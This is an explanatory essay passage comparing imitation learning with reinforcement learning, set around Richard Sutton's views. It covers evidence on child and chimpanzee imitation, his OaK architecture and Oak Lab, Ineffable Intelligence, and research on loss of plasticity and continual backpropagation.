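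| Reward | Demonstrator goes left 70% of the time | Demonstrator goes left 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the recorded turn | 70% | 30% |
| One point for matching the recorded turn | 100% | 0% |
| The payment from the branch | 100% | 100% |

Only the last learner finds the better branch when most of the demonstrations are wrong. The first two learners use different rewards, but both get them from the record.

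A model can also learn faster from imitation than from earning points for correct guesses. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, random guessing would take about 131,000 attempts on average to match a particular token and earn a point. The imitation loss uses the recorded token every time, whether or not the model would have guessed it.

Sutton objects that predicting a token in training doesn't influence what comes next. A real RL agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a later success, and that problem doesn't arise when each episode is one token long.

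### Do children and animals imitate?

Sutton disagrees with Patel's suggestion that children begin by imitating. He says that infants in their first six months wave their hands and move their eyes with no examples to copy, and that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation.

*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) supports him about newborns. The researchers tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks. An adult performed gestures, such as sticking out the tongue, and the researchers checked whether infants made each gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing others. The comparison matters because infants stick out their tongues at many interesting sights. The researchers found no reliable imitation of any gesture. Others have disputed the methods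 and found evidence of tongue imitation in the same data.

In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to use a tool to get a reward out of a box. Some of the actions were useless, but they could see this only when the box was transparent. The chimpanzees copied the useless actions when the box was opaque and mostly skipped them when it was transparent. The children generally copied them in both cases.

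Children imitate, sometimes without regard to whether an action works, and chimpanzees can imitate too. Patel also cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as Arctic seal hunting, which no individual could work out from scratch. Sutton accepts this account, but he considers imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction, and points out that squirrels learn without going to school.

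A better argument is that a child who hears "Paris" learns what the word should sound like, but nobody can show her which tongue movements will produce it. Javed points out that he would make a different sound if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does. Imitation gives the child a goal, but she has to find the movements by trial and error.

This is true of bodies, but a language model has a different problem. It produces tokens, as its demonstrators did, so the record does contain the right outputs, but it mostly lacks the thinking that people did before they wrote. A model that learns to reason by RL is more like the child, because the reward identifies correct answers and the model has to find steps that produce them.

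### How OaK would learn

As an alternative, Sutton proposes an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". Like the general agent he describes to Patel, it needs four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that represents the current situation, and a transition model that predicts the results of actions.

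The value function provides feedback long before the final reward. Someone who starts a company might wait ten years to find out whether it succeeds. If they put the chance of success at 5%, and winning their first customer raises it to 8%, the 3-point increase can reinforce what they did to win the customer. The DQN uses this method, called TD learning. The transition model learns from everything the agent observes, so most of what the agent learns need not come from the reward, which is how Sutton answers the worry that a reward contains very few bits.

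NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps by which the agent would form its own concepts. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). The example below is a simplified version.

| Step | What the agent does | Example |
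|---|---|---|
| Feature construction | Forms a new description of its situation | "The toy is making a sound" |
| Subtask | Sets itself the problem of bringing that about | Make the toy sound again |
| Option | Learns a way of behaving, and when to stop | Shake the toy until it sounds |
| Model | Learns to predict where the option leads | Shaking takes two seconds and ends with a sound |
| Planning | Uses the predictions to choose among options | Pick up the toy, then shake it |

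Options make planning much easier. A robot with ten possible movements at each moment has $10^{200}$ possible sequences of 200 movements. If it instead chooses among five options and a task takes three of them in a row, it has only 125 plans to consider, even if those three options involve 200 movements in total. The features from one round can be used in the next, which is how OaK is supposed to build new knowledge on old.

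OaK needs no demonstrator. The agent learns its options by RL on problems it sets itself, and it learns its models by prediction. But many parts are still missing. The blogger galtay's notes on the talk list eight processes that would run in parallel, with Sutton's estimates of progress ranging from "seems done" to lots of ideas but no specific proposal. Sutton said at MIT that he could not show large-scale examples mainly because reliable continual learning did not exist yet.

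Sutton also overstates how new some of this would be. In the Sequoia interview, he says no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it, but MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, did that for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games in 2019. Javed immediately narrows the claim to models built on abstractions the system discovered by itself, which is more defensible.

### Two companies

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. Sutton wrote that current deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, so they can't use the replay that protected the robots' earlier skills.

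They want agents to keep learning while in use because of what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents, so no training set or simulation can cover everything an agent will meet. Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echoes. Engineers would need to understand the problem already to generate useful artificial data for it, while the drone could collect its own data by flying. He still wants agents to learn from simulations, but from ones they have built themselves and can correct.

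Oak Lab plans to start with the learning algorithm. In ordinary training, one step size usually governs how far all the weights move in each update. Oak Lab wants each weight to have its own step size, which the system adjusts as it learns. For the same gradient, a weight with a step size of 0.0001 moves a thousandth as far as one with a step size of 0.1. If most weights have tiny step sizes, a new example will change only a few of them much, and the rest will preserve what the system learned earlier. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by such means, but he describes the cure as something the lab hopes to build over the next couple of years.

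The company's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware, since just holding that many numbers in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. If efficiency doubled every 18 months, it would improve about tenfold in five years and a hundredfold in ten. Oak Lab has not publicly demonstrated a complete OaK agent.

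Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (CFi.CN, *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能*, 2026). The London-based company plans to build RL "superlearners" on Google's cloud computers (Adshead, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts its value at $5 billion and describes its aim as superintelligence by the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. The company has no known published results showing whether those methods work outside games.

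### Networks that stop learning

Replacing imitation with RL isn't enough by itself to produce an agent that can learn for years. A network that trains for a long time can forget old skills, and it can also lose its ability to learn new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained descendants of DQN on several Atari games, one at a time in a repeating cycle. Some runs took 50 days and two billion interactions. As the agents cycled through the games, they became less able to learn good policies, even for games they had played before. This happened although they had rewards, a steady supply of new experience and weights that kept updating, which is nearly everything that critics say a model trained by imitation and then frozen lacks.

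Much of the trouble came from inactive units. A typical unit adds up its inputs, passes on the total if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. If the total becomes negative in every situation, the unit always outputs zero and the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so training can't make it active again. Abbas and colleagues found that fewer and fewer units were active as training went on, and that the gradients shrank. They got much better results by giving each unit a second output, which applies the same rule to the total with its sign reversed. One of the two outputs is then active unless the total is exactly zero.

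The DQN in Byrnes's thought experiment might therefore stall too if the world around it kept changing.

The problem also occurs outside RL. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, 2024) tested networks on thousands of small image-recognition tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart from labelled examples. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about how well a network with no hidden layers does. People supplied the labels, and the networks were trained with the same kind of log loss that imitation uses.

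Dohare and colleagues also used RL to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, although the task had not changed.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training. After each weight update, the algorithm revises its estimate of how useful each hidden unit $i$ is:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

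Here $h_i$ is the unit's current output, $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\eta$ is a number slightly below one that makes the estimate change slowly. A unit with an output of 0.8 and outgoing weights that add up to 1.5 contributes 1.2. A unit with an output of 0.5 and weights that add up to 0.04 contributes only 0.02, so removing it would barely affect the network.

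The algorithm regularly replaces the least useful unit in a layer. With 512 units and a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, this happens about once every 20 steps. The new unit gets random incoming weights, like those of a new network. Its outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it does not change the network's output. This also makes its measured usefulness zero, so the algorithm does not replace a new unit for a fixed number of steps, which gives gradient descent time to change its outgoing weights and put it to use. Sutton describes the random units as "generate" and backpropagation as the "tester", so the process combines variation, evaluation and retention inside a single network.

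Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept their ability to learn throughout the series of image tasks. The simulated robot also kept walking well when the algorithm was combined with a small penalty on large weights. Some simpler methods, including that penalty alone, also helped on the image tasks, but popular techniques such as dropout made the loss of plasticity worse.

These experiments measured how well a network learned the newest task, but not how much it remembered of earlier ones. Continual backpropagation therefore addresses loss of plasticity, and its success is not evidence that Oak Lab can prevent forgetting. The networks were also far smaller than language models.

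The algorithm works with any loss that gradient descent can reduce, including the imitation loss, so it doesn't require a reward. When an interviewer asked whether Oak Lab's methods could let language models learn continually without catastrophic forgetting, Javed said "absolutely". He doubts that developers could simply add the methods to an existing model, because the step sizes have to be learned along with everything else. They would need to train a new model with these methods from the start, but it could still learn from human text.
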